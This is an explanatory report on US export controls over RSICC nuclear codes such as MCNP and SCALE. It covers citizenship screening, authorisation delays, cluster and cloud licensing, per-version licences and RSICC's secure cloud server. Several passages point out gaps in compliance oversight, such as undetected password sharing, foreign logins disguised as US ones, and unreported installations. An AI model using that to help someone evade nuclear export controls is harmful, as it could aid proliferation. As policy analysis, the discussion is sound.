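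DOE's policy goes beyond the requirements of Part 810 by requiring review of every request that involves an unlisted country, even for less sensitive RSICC codes. The Chinese student would face the same review for a program that models heat in stored fuel as for MCNP. RSICC's agreement sets no criteria or time limit for this review, so applicants have little information to help them decide whether to wait or use a different code.

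Applicants for MCNP classes go through a similar check, because Part 810 counts instruction and training as assistance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP® Online Class Registration* (2021) requires them to list all their citizenships and any US permanent residency. The form's staff section has one set of boxes for people who need only a check against the denied-party lists, and another for the dates when an NNSA office received the request and approved or denied it.

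### Where the packages go

Valentine's ten-year table of RSICC's leading countries includes 22 foreign countries, 21 of which are on Appendix A. The United States, Canada, France, England and South Korea lead the table, followed by Germany (694 packages), Sweden (299), Belgium (263), Spain (258), Taiwan (251), Japan (236), Argentina (222), Switzerland (213) and Italy (206). Brazil had 170 and South Africa 150.

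The exception is China, with 146 packages, slightly more than the Netherlands or Australia. The table does not separate MCNP from the rest of the catalogue, so these may have been mostly data and minor codes. Still, they show that being off the list has not meant a complete ban. India and Russia, which both have large nuclear industries, do not appear in the table, so each had fewer packages than Finland's 101.

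These figures can't show how many foreign citizens RSICC serves. The table probably goes by the customer's address, so it would count a Chinese student in Michigan under the United States. The figures also can't show how much of the pattern is due to export control, since some countries might make few requests because they have few nuclear engineers or have good codes of their own.

### How long a specific authorisation takes

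The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 89 specific authorisations that DOE granted from 2008 to 2013. An application goes through an initial review at DOE, a review by the other departments, and a final review that ends with the Secretary. GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014) reports how long each stage took.

| Stage | DOE's target | Median time | Longest time | Took over 30 days |
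|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days | 80 of 89 |
| Interagency review | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days | 85 of 89 |
| Final review | None | 125 days | 921 days | 86 of 89 |

The three medians add up to 301 days, which is not exactly the median for the whole process but suggests that ten months was typical. Eighteen of the authorisations were for deemed exports, so these delays already affected foreign citizens inside the United States before the 2015 rule extended the requirement to more nationalities.

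DOE knew about the problem, but in 2015 it refused to write a deadline into the regulation because it often has to wait for assurances from foreign governments. With a deadline, it would have to reject any application whose assurances came late. Instead, it promised better procedures, including an electronic application system.

The average processing time rose from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400 by 2018, according to a study described in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*. The institute is the industry's trade association and wants faster approvals, but it took the figures from DOE records. Morgan Lewis reported in *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021) that the average was nine months in fiscal 2019 and 2020, still well above the 1990s average. DOE's 2026 announcement about Thailand mentions further automation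 of the electronic system but gives no processing time.

Many applicants wait and do not get approval. Of the 30 applications DOE closed in fiscal 2020, the Secretary approved 15 and denied 4, applicants withdrew 10, and DOE returned 1 without action. GAO's sample contained only successful applications, so it leaves out people who gave up. Small businesses told DOE that their first request took up to 40 hours of legal help, and DOE notes that such firms often apply to transfer computer codes.

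Most of these numbers probably come from companies with large contracts, and DOE may handle one person's request for RSICC software more quickly. But a student who applied in September and waited nine months, instead of the usual two weeks, would get an answer in June, after the course had finished.

### Citizenship as a screening criterion

The practical argument for screening by citizenship is that citizenship is easy to verify. A passport or visa settles most cases in minutes, while no document can show how a person intends to use a program. RSICC gets only part of this benefit because it does not ask applicants for proof of citizenship.

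Screening by citizenship also reflects the agreements that the United States relies on to prevent proliferation. When a country has a cooperation agreement and accepts inspections, the United States can complain to its government if the technology is diverted, and inspectors have some chance of noticing. Neither safeguard is as likely to help if a graduate takes a code home to a country without those commitments, where the government may also put pressure on people who never meant any harm. This is the most persuasive argument for the rule, and it does not depend on suspicion of the individual applicant, but it applies better to someone who will return home than to someone who left as a young child.

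DOE also describes the list as a way to avoid unnecessary reviews. With it, officials can let thousands of French, Canadian and Korean requests through without studying them, and spend their time on the rest.

Nationality, however, is a crude sign of what an individual will do. Thai citizens became eligible for general authorisation in April 2026, and Egyptians lost it at the end of 2022, with no change in the conduct of the people concerned. Before the 2015 rule, a group of US power companies asked DOE to list New Zealand, citing its record in the main nonproliferation agreements. DOE replied that membership of such treaties was important but not sufficient. New Zealand is still not on the list, so a student from there faces the same requirement as one from China.

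Getting a green card can also change the screening result immediately, because Part 810 exempts permanent residents. The exemption is sensible, since they have passed government checks and have stronger ties to the United States. But doctoral students often finish their theses before they become eligible for a green card.

Universities objected to the rule on behalf of such students. The Association of University Export Control Officers told DOE that its plan would burden research with new requirements and threaten academic collaboration. DOE answered that most university work is fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and that Part 810 exempts such research.

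Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Controls*, a guide for its researchers, supports DOE's general point by stating that most nuclear research at the university needs no federal authorisation. It advises staff who are unsure whether they need approval to contact the export control office before giving foreign colleagues access to controlled nuclear technology.

DOE's answer is less helpful to someone who needs MCNP, because the exemption covers the results of fundamental research but not the controlled codes used to produce them. The Chinese student can publish every dose rate in the thesis and discuss it with anyone, but is still not allowed to have the program that calculated it. A supervisor can avoid the problem by giving the MCNP work to an American, but then the foreign student misses the training. DOE doesn't estimate how many students this affects, either in its account of the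 universities' complaint or in its reply, so the size of the burden is unknown.

Part 810 makes an exception for staff at licensed nuclear facilities. DOE accepts them whatever their citizenship because Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require a psychological interview, drug testing and a check of their employment history. DOE refused to extend the exception to people who had passed only an FBI criminal records check. A thorough enough investigation of a person can therefore replace screening by citizenship, but RSICC could not afford one for every applicant on its present fees.

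Using citizenship to decide which applicants need closer review is easier to defend than using it to refuse them. RSICC comes close to this when the review can end in access to the server. The approach works less well when the review takes most of a year, because a student with a deadline may have to give up before DOE decides.

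## The ban on redistribution and its rules for shared computers

RSICC approves one person at a time, but large MCNP calculations often run on a cluster, a group of linked computers that a university or company shares. A precise result can take more particle histories than a laptop can handle. Users in other departments, the staff who maintain the cluster, and anyone who gets hold of a password can all access a copy installed there, though RSICC may have approved only a few of them.

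Under the ban on redistribution in RSICC's single-user licence, the licensee is responsible for keeping everyone else, including IT staff, from accessing the software, because access alone may count as an export violation. A technician who backs up a student's disk could therefore put the student in breach, even if the technician never runs MCNP.

RSICC also tells users not to post software or manuals on the internet. The rule on manuals looks out of date for the two most popular packages, since the same newsletter refers SCALE users to an online manual and RSICC's home page does the same for MCNP users.

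The licence allows copies only for backup or archiving. Read literally, it would stop Hannah Doyle from giving her file even to a colleague who has his own licence. RSICC's guidance for servers and clusters, last updated in November 2022, relaxes this rule for shared machines by letting any number of people use one installed copy if each has a licence for it.

### Conditions for a server or cluster

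The operator's institution must own and physically control the machine, which must be in a single named country. If that country is not the United States, it must be listed in Appendix A, and the site must not be on the Commerce Department's list of restricted entities. One named person oversees the RSICC software and reports to RSICC every year.

Every administrator who could access the source or the executable must register with RSICC and get approval for the exact version installed. Valentine gives citizenship as the reason. Without this rule, someone DOE had refused as a user could get the code by taking a job in the computing department. The administrator's licence does not include permission to run the code.

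Before opening an account, the administrator must obtain an electronic copy of the user's licence and check that the user still works or studies at the organisation named on it. If the user has moved, the administrator must refuse access until RSICC approves a new request. The account should give access only to the licensed version. RSICC gives the example that a user licensed for SCALE 6.1 should not be able to run 6.0 or 6.2.

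RSICC expects operators to use file permissions and identity checks such as multi-factor authentication. It recommends removing the source code after installation, because some users are licensed only for the executable. Operators must also have procedures for retiring old disks, so that discarded hardware does not still contain the code.

Other conditions depend on location and citizenship. Administrators may not give access to anyone outside the cluster's country unless that person has a special licence, described below. Citizens of countries not listed in Appendix A need approval from DOE's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control. Anyone RSICC has approved only for its own secure cloud server may not use any other server.

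### Two administrators and five users

Suppose Doyle's university runs a cluster with the MCNP6.2 and MCNP6.3.1 executables. Ruth Keller and Daniel Roy maintain the cluster, and five people ask to use it. All of these people are invented. The table's last column applies RSICC's conditions as written.

| Person | Role and citizenship | RSICC approval | Access on this cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller | Administrator, US | Both versions, as administrator | Maintains both; may not run either |
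| Roy | Administrator, Canada | MCNP6.2, as administrator | Maintains 6.2; must be unable to reach 6.3.1 |
| Doyle | Doctoral student, US | MCNP6.3.1 | 6.3.1 |
| Morel | Postdoctoral researcher, France | MCNP6.2 | 6.2, while she is in the United States |
| Nair | Engineer, India, with US permanent residence | MCNP6.3.1 | 6.3.1, if DOE's nonproliferation office has approved him |
| Li | Doctoral student, China | RSICC's secure server only | Neither |
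| Ortiz | Engineer, US | Both versions, through her former employer | Neither, until RSICC approves a new request |

Roy's position would be hard to maintain in practice. An administrator can usually open every file on a machine, so file permissions that stop Doyle from running MCNP6.2 would not stop Roy from copying MCNP6.3.1. The university could move the newer version to a computer that Roy does not manage, but getting him the second licence would be simpler.

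Nair's case shows a gap between the regulation and RSICC's guidance. Part 810's exemption for permanent residents would let him receive his own copy, but the cluster conditions refer only to citizenship. RSICC may have left the exemption out by oversight, but a cautious administrator would ask before opening the account. The same wording would raise the same problem for a US citizen with a second passport from an unlisted country.

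Keller could not work out the whole table from the documents that users send her. The sample MCNP licence has spaces for the package, request number, name, job title, employer and address, which are enough to decide the cases of Doyle and Ortiz. It has no space for citizenship or end use. Keller would not learn from it that Nair is Indian. If Doyle began modelling a ship's reactor, nothing in Keller's paperwork would show that she had gone beyond her approval, and RSICC does not ask administrators to check.

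### The licence for several organisations

Morel's access depends on where she is. If she spends the summer in France and logs in to the cluster from there, Keller must cut off her access, even though France is on Appendix A and Morel could have applied for MCNP from Paris. Taking the program on a laptop would not solve the problem, because the export control agreement, as Valentine describes it, restricts re-export (taking or sending a code to another country after RSICC has supplied it).

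RSICC offers a Single User Multi-Organization licence for people who work across borders (published terms dated July 2018). It still covers one person, but lists additional foreign sites where that person may use the code. The user may also log in to a cluster from another country if the licence lists the cluster's organisation.

The applicant must have received the code directly from RSICC. For each site, the applicant gives the organisation's full name, street address and a contact, usually the host or system administrator. The end-use statement must explain why the applicant needs the extra access; otherwise RSICC will consider only a standard licence. Staff then check that each contact has a valid licence for the same version, also obtained directly from RSICC. A contact without one must apply and receive approval before the main request can go ahead. RSICC may approve some sites in a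 request and refuse others.

The user pays a fee for every approved location. At the standard rate of $940, an American engineer approved to use one version at a home site and at sites in Canada and France would pay $2,820, assuming the home site counts as a location. If neither foreign contact had a licence yet, their two fees would bring the total to $4,700.

The multi-organisation licence is not available to anyone who is a citizen of, or is in, a country outside Appendix A. The guidance for clusters lets DOE approve such people individually, but this licence has no equivalent provision. An international project can therefore use the licence to move its French and Canadian staff between sites, but an Indian colleague has to stay with one organisation or use RSICC's own server.

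### Commercial clouds

A company that rents computers from Amazon or Microsoft doesn't own or physically control them, so it cannot meet the ordinary cluster conditions. RSICC has separate rules for commercial clouds, last updated in September 2024. The service must be physically within US jurisdiction and meet security requirements consistent with Impact Level 4, a Defense Department standard for clouds that hold sensitive but unclassified information. RSICC notes that the administrators of services at this level are US persons, a category that includes citizens and permanent residents.

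AWS GovCloud (US) and Microsoft Azure Government both qualify, and some of RSICC's American customers have used them. The customer's employee who arranges the installation must have a licence. The customer should remove the source code after installation, give access only to people with licences, and record that it has verified each licence.

RSICC relies on the Defense Department standard for Amazon's and Microsoft's own administrators instead of requiring them to be licensed individually. This is practical, since RSICC could hardly process applications from everyone who maintains a large cloud. But it means that a university technician must obtain approval for MCNP6.3.1 by name, while a cloud company's technician needs only to meet the provider's general requirements.

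The rules also favour US users. Only people licensed in the United States may run RSICC software on these services, and RSICC does not support commercial clouds elsewhere. An engineer licensed in France cannot rent capacity from a French provider, however secure, and has to use her own computer or a cluster that her institution owns.

RSICC names Hoonify as the only private server operator in the United States that provides access to MCNP. Hoonify's customers use a server where MCNP is already available, while GovCloud customers rent computers and must install the code themselves. Hoonify's staff follow the server and cluster requirements and make sure that every user has a valid RSICC licence. This could suit a small firm with no administrator of its own, but it means that a company that earns money from users also decides whether their licences are valid.

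### Purdue's central server

Purdue University restricts RSICC software on its own computers to one dedicated server, and its export control office checks each user's paperwork before IT staff grant access. Purdue IT's *RSICC software access* describes another form of proof, in which the user asks RSICC to e-mail a history of their past requests and forwards it to a staff member.

Los Alamos accepts the same e-mail from people who register for its MCNP classes. The example from RSICC (2023) includes a customer ID and a request number. But a user could alter the e-mail before forwarding it, just as they could alter an electronic copy of a licence. An administrator with doubts would need to confirm the request number with RSICC.

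Purdue is stricter than RSICC about cloud services. It bars RSICC software from any that RSICC does not host itself, including GovCloud and Azure Government. Because the export control office has only one server to supervise, it has fewer places to check and fewer administrators to license. Researchers lose some flexibility, particularly if they need more computing power than that server can supply.

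A central server also makes it easier to end someone's access. People who leave Purdue must notify both RSICC and the export control office, which helps them dispose of any software and works with the IT staff to close their access. Closing an account works even if the former user does nothing, but it doesn't affect any copy the user has. Purdue reminds people to keep any discs safe and not to share them.

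Other universities put the same duties into their own procedures. At the University of Florida, UFIT Research Computing's *MCNP Policies and Procedures* requires the lead researcher or class instructor to list every user and supply each person's RSICC authorisation before the group can use MCNP on the HiPerGator cluster. If an instructor doesn't follow the procedure, the class gets neither the software nor any computing time. One student's missing authorisation could therefore hold up everyone else, so the instructor has a good reason to collect them all.

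Texas A&M University's *RSICC Software Requests* requires every approval to refer to Texas A&M. RSICC asks only that a user's licence match the user's current organisation, so a visitor from a national laboratory might satisfy RSICC but still not get an account at Texas A&M.

### What RSICC can verify

Operators must send RSICC a list of users when they ask to host the software, and an updated list by 30 November each year. The list includes each person's full name, customer number, organisation, request numbers and packages, which RSICC can compare with its own records. If Keller had mistakenly given Ortiz an account, RSICC could discover that her request number belonged to a licence tied to her former employer. It could also see that Li had approval only for the secure server.

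The comparison works only for people on the list. An operator who carelessly or deliberately lets someone in without a licence may also leave that person out of the report. The report can also come too late. A user who joins in December may not appear in it until the following November, and a student could have finished the calculations and left by then. Customers of commercial clouds should send a similar report each November.

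RSICC can check its files to see whether a named administrator has a licence for the right version, and it checks the foreign contacts on a multi-organisation licence before approving it. It could use public information to confirm that a cloud service meets the Defense Department's standard. At Purdue, the export control office also examines each user's papers locally. RSICC has no such help when a licensee installs the code on a small departmental server without telling anyone.

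RSICC relies on the operator to comply with most of the technical duties. It cannot tell from a list of names whether the source code is still on the machine, whether the file permissions work, or whether an old disk was recycled with MCNP still on it. It also cannot see two students sharing a password, or a user logging in from abroad through a connection that appears to be American. The guidance does not provide for inspections or set a penalty for a missing report.

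Operators still have reasons to be careful. A false report, like an applicant's false declaration, could become evidence, and Valentine describes RSICC's record-keeping as a way for the government to monitor the use of US nuclear technology. But the reports list only who was able to run a code, not who ran it, how often or on what problem. Many clusters already log each user's jobs, so RSICC could ask for a summary with little extra work. That would reveal an account that ran MCNP day and night for a supposed class exercise, though someone would still have to read the input files to find out what the user was modelling.

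## Separate licences for each version and for source code

RSICC licenses each release of MCNP separately, and it licenses source code separately from executables. When it approves Hannah Doyle's request, she gets one release in one form, and she must ask again if she wants another release or the source code. An administrator who runs both MCNP6.2 and MCNP6.3.1 on a cluster therefore has to limit each release to the users licensed for it.

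### What comes with MCNP6.3.1

Los Alamos sent MCNP6.3.1 to RSICC in May 2025, according to *MCNP6 Developments*, a talk to users that July (Rising, 2025), and announced on 18 September that the public could request it. The wait was longer for the previous release, MCNP6.3, which Los Alamos dates to February 2023 but outside users could not request until the end of August. A university class that applied in late August 2025 would have received MCNP6.3, and every student would have needed a new approval to move to MCNP6.3.1 a few weeks later.

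According to Rising, MCNP has about 500,000 lines of code, including the utilities and the files that control how it compiles. Los Alamos also supplies data for some of the physics models, a tool for downloading nuclear data, and a set of tests to check the program against known results. It publishes the user and theory manual, the build guide and the test report on its website, so anyone can study the methods behind MCNP without applying to RSICC. The licence controls access to the working program, which would take a newcomer years to write and test.

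The nuclear data are the measured probabilities that a particle will scatter, be absorbed or split a nucleus at each energy. They used to come with the program. Two of the three discs listed in RSICC's *MCNP6.2* (2018) contain only additional data, nearly 8 gigabytes in total. Users of MCNP6.3.1 download the data from Los Alamos instead.

The change was probably made partly because physicists revise the data on their own schedule. Users can now adopt a new library without waiting for a new release of MCNP or applying for another licence. Another likely reason is that the data are already public, so sending the files through RSICC would add work and keep them from almost nobody. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, offers libraries in MCNP's format through its Data Bank. The software for converting data to this format is open source, according to the Data Bank's page *MCNP (RSICC-ONLY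 CCC-850)*.

Los Alamos has also made some of the software around MCNP open source. In 2020 it published CGMF, a program that simulates what a nucleus emits when it splits, and it built a version of CGMF into MCNP6.3.1. Another program, Whisper, helps engineers set safety margins against accidental chain reactions. In 2018 RSICC left Whisper's source code out of the executable-only package. By July 2025, according to Rising, an open-source release was pending.

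### Source code and executables

RSICC supplies only the executable of MCNP or SCALE by default, so an applicant who needs the source code must explain why in the end-use statement or the comments. The default seems to have been different in 2018, when RSICC described the main MCNP6.2 package as including source code and said it would supply the executable-only version "if restrictions apply". Americans to whom no restrictions applied apparently did not have to justify requesting the source code.

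With the executable, Doyle can model any cask that the manual's input options can describe, but she cannot change how MCNP does the calculation. Two of the changes Rising listed for MCNP6.3.1 show why this matters. One set of physics routines could previously handle no more than 500 nuclides, or types of atomic nucleus. A user with the source code could have tried to raise that limit and recompile the program, while everyone else had to wait for the new release. Another change corrected the directions of electrons created by high-energy photons, which the code had calculated using the photon's energy instead of the electron's. A researcher with the source code can trace such an error to the faulty line and fix it.

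Source code also allows a user to compile MCNP for a computer that cannot run the supplied executables, add a new physical model, or connect MCNP to a program that calculates heat and fluid flow. A weapons programme could use it to adapt MCNP to problems its developers never supported, or copy its methods into its own program. It could also keep MCNP working on new computers that cannot run the old executables.

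Withholding source code does more to prevent people from adapting the program than to prevent misuse that needs no changes to it. A user with only the executable can still calculate the multiplication factor, k, for any arrangement of material they describe. RSICC tries to prevent prohibited calculations by screening users and their stated purposes.

RSICC does not publish a standard for judging justifications. Doyle would presumably have a good case if she wanted to test a new method of tracking particles through thick concrete, since she would have to change the program. Curiosity about how MCNP works would be a weaker reason, because the theory manual is public. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives a more definite example for SCALE. People who want to test the unfinished version 7.0 must have a source licence, and the laboratory provides a sample statement they can adapt.

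NNSA must approve any request for source from an applicant who is not a US person, a condition RSICC (2023) also stated when it released SCALE 6.3 that April. Nair, the Indian engineer with a green card, counts as a US person and does not need this approval. Morel, the French postdoctoral researcher, can have the executable because France is on Appendix A, but she needs NNSA's approval for source unless she has permanent residence. Appendix A therefore matters less for source than for the executable.

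### A new request for each version

RSICC gives the example that a person with a licence only for MCNP5 should not have access to MCNP6.1. Someone who already had MCNP5 had to apply for MCNP6.1 in the same way as a new user. At least at first, the MCNP6.1 package also contained two older codes, MCNP5 and MCNPX, so someone approved for it in 2013 received all three programs.

Los Alamos issued five releases from MCNP6.1 in July 2013 to MCNP6.3.1 in May 2025, so a user who wanted to stay current needed five approvals in twelve years. Updating was easier when users could install patches, small files that updated an existing copy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP5* (2006) offered patches from December 2003 and September 2004, but it provided none for the next update and recommended that users get the whole program from RSICC.

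Requiring a new request for each version lets RSICC screen people again when their circumstances or the rules have changed. A Colombian engineer could have received MCNP6.2 under the general authorisation in 2019. The Secretary removed Colombia from Appendix A before RSICC opened MCNP6.3 to requests, so her request for that version would have gone to DOE. Separate licences also give officials a chance to consider new features before RSICC distributes them.

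The disadvantage is that corrections reach users more slowly. Rising took six slides to list the errors that MCNP6.3.1 fixed. One error made the program load the wrong gamma-ray energies for some nuclides, which could affect calculations of the radiation from activated material. An engineer with MCNP6.3 has to go through another review to get the correction and may have to pay another fee. People use the program to protect workers and patients, so the delay is a safety risk.

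Some users want an older version. A company that has spent months comparing MCNP6.2 with experiments, for example, would have to repeat much of that work before relying on a new release. RSICC archives old versions but lists only the latest, so Valentine told users to select the current version and name the one they need in a comment. RSICC charges for each version.

Making someone who has MCNP6.3.1 apply separately for MCNP6.2 adds little security, since the older program is generally less capable. A better reason for separate licences is that they give RSICC a record of who received each release. If investigators found an unauthorised copy of MCNP6.2, RSICC could give them a list of the people it had supplied with that version.

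### DOE's assertion of control over SCALE

In January 2023, applicants for RSICC's training courses could get SCALE 6.2 from RSICC, the NEA Data Bank, or the Research Organization for Information Science and Technology (RIST) in Japan (RSICC, 2023).

DOE asserted jurisdiction over SCALE on 21 February 2023, according to the NEA Data Bank's *SCALE (RSICC-ONLY CCC-834)*. The assertion covered every version that the Data Bank had distributed, and the Data Bank stopped supplying all of them. RSICC gives the same month for the assertion.

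The conflicting evidence is a sentence in Valentine's slides from February and December 2024 that still describes the assertion as "under consideration". The same sentence appears in an earlier talk, *Nuclear Criticality Safety Repository, Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Bowen, Valentine and Henley, 23 February 2023).

The RSICC part of that talk is dated "February 2022" on its title page, which is probably a misprint. It includes distribution figures for all of fiscal 2022, which ended in September, so Valentine must have finished it after that. If he wrote the sentence early in 2023, it was correct at the time, but DOE acted two days before the talk. The 2024 presentations most likely repeated it by mistake.

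RSICC was slow to tell its customers about the change. Its March 2023 newsletter reported no changes to the catalogue. Its April announcement of SCALE 6.3 mentioned the limits on source code but not DOE's decision. In June, Valentine included SCALE in a list of codes under Part 810, then left it out of a similar list on the next slide. A customer outside the Appendix A destinations could easily have missed the change until RSICC reviewed their request.

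RSICC now supplies SCALE to US persons and citizens of Appendix A countries, and considers others case by case for restricted or cloud access. The new control did not reduce the total number of copies. According to quarterly counts from Bowen and colleagues, RSICC sent out 867 in fiscal 2022 and more in each of the next two years. The largest jump came between April and June 2023, just after the release of SCALE 6.3, so much of it probably came from existing users who wanted the new version. Some of the increase may also have come from people who would previously have gone to the Data Bank. The totals do not show how many applicants lost access because of their citizenship.

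### Copies that users already had

The NEA Data Bank told users that licences issued before 21 February 2023 remained valid. Suppose an engineer from a country outside Appendix A had obtained SCALE 6.2 from the Data Bank in 2022. She could keep running it, but she could no longer get a newer version in the ordinary way. If she gave her copy to a colleague in her country, she might now be violating Part 810 as well as her licence.

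RSICC's own licences bring old copies under the new rules more gradually. A licence lapses when its holder changes employer or purpose, and the holder must then make a new request under Part 810. An engineer who stays in one job on one project could therefore keep an old copy for decades.

Old copies also become less useful, because their holders miss corrections and new data and may lose access to training. RSICC advertised fifteen practical tutorials for the SCALE workshop in June 2026, and all of them required a licence for SCALE 6.3. But the physics of a chain reaction does not change, so a program that gave reliable answers in 2022 still does, and a weapons programme might need only one working version.

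DOE's decision could stop official distributors from supplying more copies and give prosecutors a basis for acting against later transfers. It could not reveal where the old copies were, remove them from anyone's computer, or undo what people had learned from the source code. A government that restricted an AI model after its developer had published the weights would face the same problem, and people who already had the weights could also keep improving the model.

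### The NEA Data Bank stops supplying MCNP

The NEA Data Bank was also once a major source of MCNP. In the early years of MCNP5, Los Alamos National Laboratory directed Americans to RSICC and described the NEA as the international distributor of the same package. The Data Bank now supplies no version of MCNP and labels the code "RSICC-only".

The Data Bank does not explain when or why this changed. The current wording of its notice dates from January 2023 or later, because it cites a Los Alamos document from that month, but the distribution may have ended years earlier. DOE's decision on SCALE was probably not the cause, because RSICC's export control agreement already placed MCNP under Part 810 in 2016. A more plausible reason is that a general authorisation limits retransfer, and the Data Bank's job was to pass codes on.

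SCALE still has one foreign distributor, RIST. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *How To Order SCALE* listed RSICC, the Data Bank and RIST, but the laboratory's *Obtaining the Software* lists only RSICC and RIST. Neither page explains why RIST kept its role. RIST may have kept it partly because it is in Japan, an Appendix A country, whereas the Data Bank supplied codes to users in many countries.

The NEA in Paris continues to support MCNP users, although they have to request the code from RSICC in Tennessee. It offers nuclear data, and it hosted two week-long MCNP courses in the year before Rising's talk.

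Because RSICC is the only distributor of MCNP, DOE can change a rule once and expect every new request to be screened the same way. However, foreign users lose a distributor closer to home and have to wait whenever RSICC falls behind. RSICC's records may also be incomplete for older versions, so investigators who found a leaked copy of MCNP5 might also need the Data Bank's files to identify everyone who had lawfully received it.

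## The secure cloud server, where users run a code without a copy

RSICC cannot take back a copy of MCNP once it has sent one out. For some applicants, it therefore keeps the program on a secure cloud server at Oak Ridge and lets them send their calculations there. Users get results without a copy of the program, much as they would from a hosted AI model without its weights. The server is private, unlike the commercial clouds on which licensed customers install their own copies.

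### Why RSICC built it and who may use it

Valentine first proposed the server to NNSA in a few white papers in 2013, according to *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals to use certain U.S. nuclear codes*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy and NNSA's Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control provided funding in 2014, and the server opened in April 2015. The nonproliferation office also reviews requests from citizens of unlisted countries, so it helped fund an alternative for people it might otherwise have had to refuse. Changes to Part 810 in 2015 also increased the need for that alternative.

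When RSICC announced the server in May 2015, it set three conditions for using it. The applicant had to come from a country for which exports needed a specific authorisation, and had to be someone who would probably be refused the software or given only restricted access. Giving them access also had to be in the US government's interest. RSICC would automatically consider students, teachers and researchers at US universities, and people who worked with US organisations. Anyone else needed a request from an RSICC sponsor and approval from RSICC's regulators.

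RSICC, not the applicant, decided which requests to consider for the server. It screened every request for MCNP, SCALE or RELAP and sent those from people who might qualify to the regulators. Applicants who won approval but did not accept the server's terms received no access to the code.

These conditions exclude the people whom the government trusts most from the server. A French student can get a copy of MCNP but not an account on the server, even though RSICC can monitor how she uses the server and cannot monitor how she uses a copy. Valentine also recommended the server for users without enough computing power of their own, but lacking computing power would not qualify the French student for an account.

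RSICC's current rules are shorter and more cautious. They allow citizens of unlisted countries cloud access to MCNP or SCALE only in limited cases. RSICC charges those who have to pay for this access nearly twice the standard fee.

### One job, from upload to result

Li, the hypothetical Chinese doctoral student who could not use the university cluster, is approved to use only the server. Suppose Li, like Hannah Doyle, wants to know the radiation dose outside a storage cask.

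Li first writes an input file, which is a page or more of plain text. It describes the cask's shape and materials, the radiation source inside it, and the quantities MCNP should count. For example, the line `10 CZ 90` defines a cylinder with a radius of 90 cm. To try a thinner wall, Li changes 90 to 85. The manual is public, so Li can write the file on a laptop, but has to send it to Oak Ridge to find out whether it runs.

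The table shows what happens to the job from that point. Its entries are based on RSICC's and Valentine's descriptions of the server, except for the right to download results. That right is an inference, because foreign engineers could hardly design anything with the server if they had to leave their results on it.

| Step | What Li can see | What Li can take away | What Li can change |
|---|---|---|---|
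| Log in | The login page | Nothing | Li's own password |
| Upload the input | Whether the server accepts the file | Nothing new | The text of the input |
| Run MCNP | Error messages | No part of the program | The input, before another run |
| Read the result | Doses and their statistical errors | The output file | Li's own copy of the output |
| Finish | Li's own files | Anything already saved | Nothing in the copies RSICC keeps |

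The server accepts only ASCII text (plain letters, numbers and symbols) and blocks users who try to upload anything else. This suits MCNP, whose input is text, and keeps out compiled programs that might search the machine or copy its contents. Scripts, which are lists of commands for the computer, are also plain text, so RSICC must also limit the commands that users can run. Researchers who want to connect MCNP to their own compiled programs cannot upload them.

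Valentine called the server "its own island" because it has no connection to the laboratory's standard computing systems. Someone who broke out of a user account would still have no direct route to the rest of Oak Ridge. RSICC installed executables on the server but no source code. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Computing Resources* page, users submit their analyses without access even to the executables, so Li can start MCNP but cannot open or download it.

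An executable should be useless to a hacker who steals it because, according to Valentine, RSICC has taken steps to ensure that the programs will not work on any other computer. Valentine did not explain how, and he is the only source for the claim. Skilled programmers can sometimes remove such locks. Even then, the hacker would only get a program that thousands of customers already have, and stealing a customer's laptop might be an easier way to get it.

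Unlike a licence, the server lets RSICC end a user's access without relying on the user to destroy a disc or keep a promise. When Li graduates, RSICC can close the account, and Li can no longer run MCNP. Li still keeps the results and anything learned from the work. This does not matter when the work is on a cask, but a person who wanted to know whether a certain arrangement of plutonium would sustain a chain reaction would need only one number, k, and could write it down.

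### How ITER's engineers worked before

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its members include the United States and three countries that are not on Appendix A: China, India and Russia. The project chose MCNP as its design tool, so some contributors had to use a code they could not lawfully receive in the ordinary way.

RSICC's first solution was a server that outside users could not operate themselves, so they sent each job to someone at Oak Ridge to run. Valentine called it "archaic" and said errors took much longer to fix. An engineer who had left out a bracket or defined two overlapping shapes would have to wait for the error message from Oak Ridge, correct the file and send it again, and complicated models usually contain several such mistakes. On the cloud server, the engineer sees the error message quickly and can rerun the job at once.

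Under the old arrangement, staff handled every job and could question a strange one before running it. On the new server the job runs first, and RSICC can examine the files later. This is faster but loses the early security check, although a busy technician may not have looked closely at what the input described.

In NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2017, though other articles in the issue date it to 2016), Valentine wrote that ITER's contributors could not meet their obligations to design the shielding and safety systems without the new server. In his conference paper, he wrote only that doing so would be difficult. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because the contributors had already been getting MCNP results through Oak Ridge's staff. Better shielding calculations also save money, since designers who are unsure of a dose add extra material to be safe.

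### How many people use it

FedScoop reported that 80 people had access. The article is undated, but it must be from 2016, because it dates the server's opening to April "of last year" and RSICC announced the server in May 2015. It was published before a workshop planned for late that autumn or early winter.

The other early figures are consistent with this. Valentine's 2016 conference paper reports that over 80 people had access, most of them foreign nationals at US universities. His article for NNSA gives about 50, but counts only those actively using the server. Their work included nuclear security, nonproliferation, reactor design, medicine and fusion. RSICC had more than 16,000 active customers at the time, so about one in 200 had access to the server.

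RSICC had built the server for more users. The May 2015 announcement gave its speed as 12 teraflops, or 12 trillion calculations a second. A year later, Valentine gave a theoretical peak of 24.6 teraflops, enough for 100 to 200 people at once. With 100 people working, each would have had about a quarter of a teraflop, roughly the power of a good desktop computer of the time. That is plenty for coursework, but a researcher with a very large model would have had more trouble, because RSICC does not let its cloud users run the codes on any other server or cluster.

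Valentine hoped to expand access, particularly for Russians. Criticality safety researchers at Russian institutes wanted MCNP but could not get it, and without it they could not attend the Nuclear Energy Agency's training courses. The planned workshop, a joint project with the agency's Data Bank, was meant for people in this position.

RSICC's regular presentations give no later count of users, so the current number is unknown. Valentine's slides from December 2024 list the server among RSICC's current operations and give ITER as the example, as his slides from 2022 and 2023 did. RSICC's staff page also still lists one person as responsible for the server's technical management, so the server is still running.

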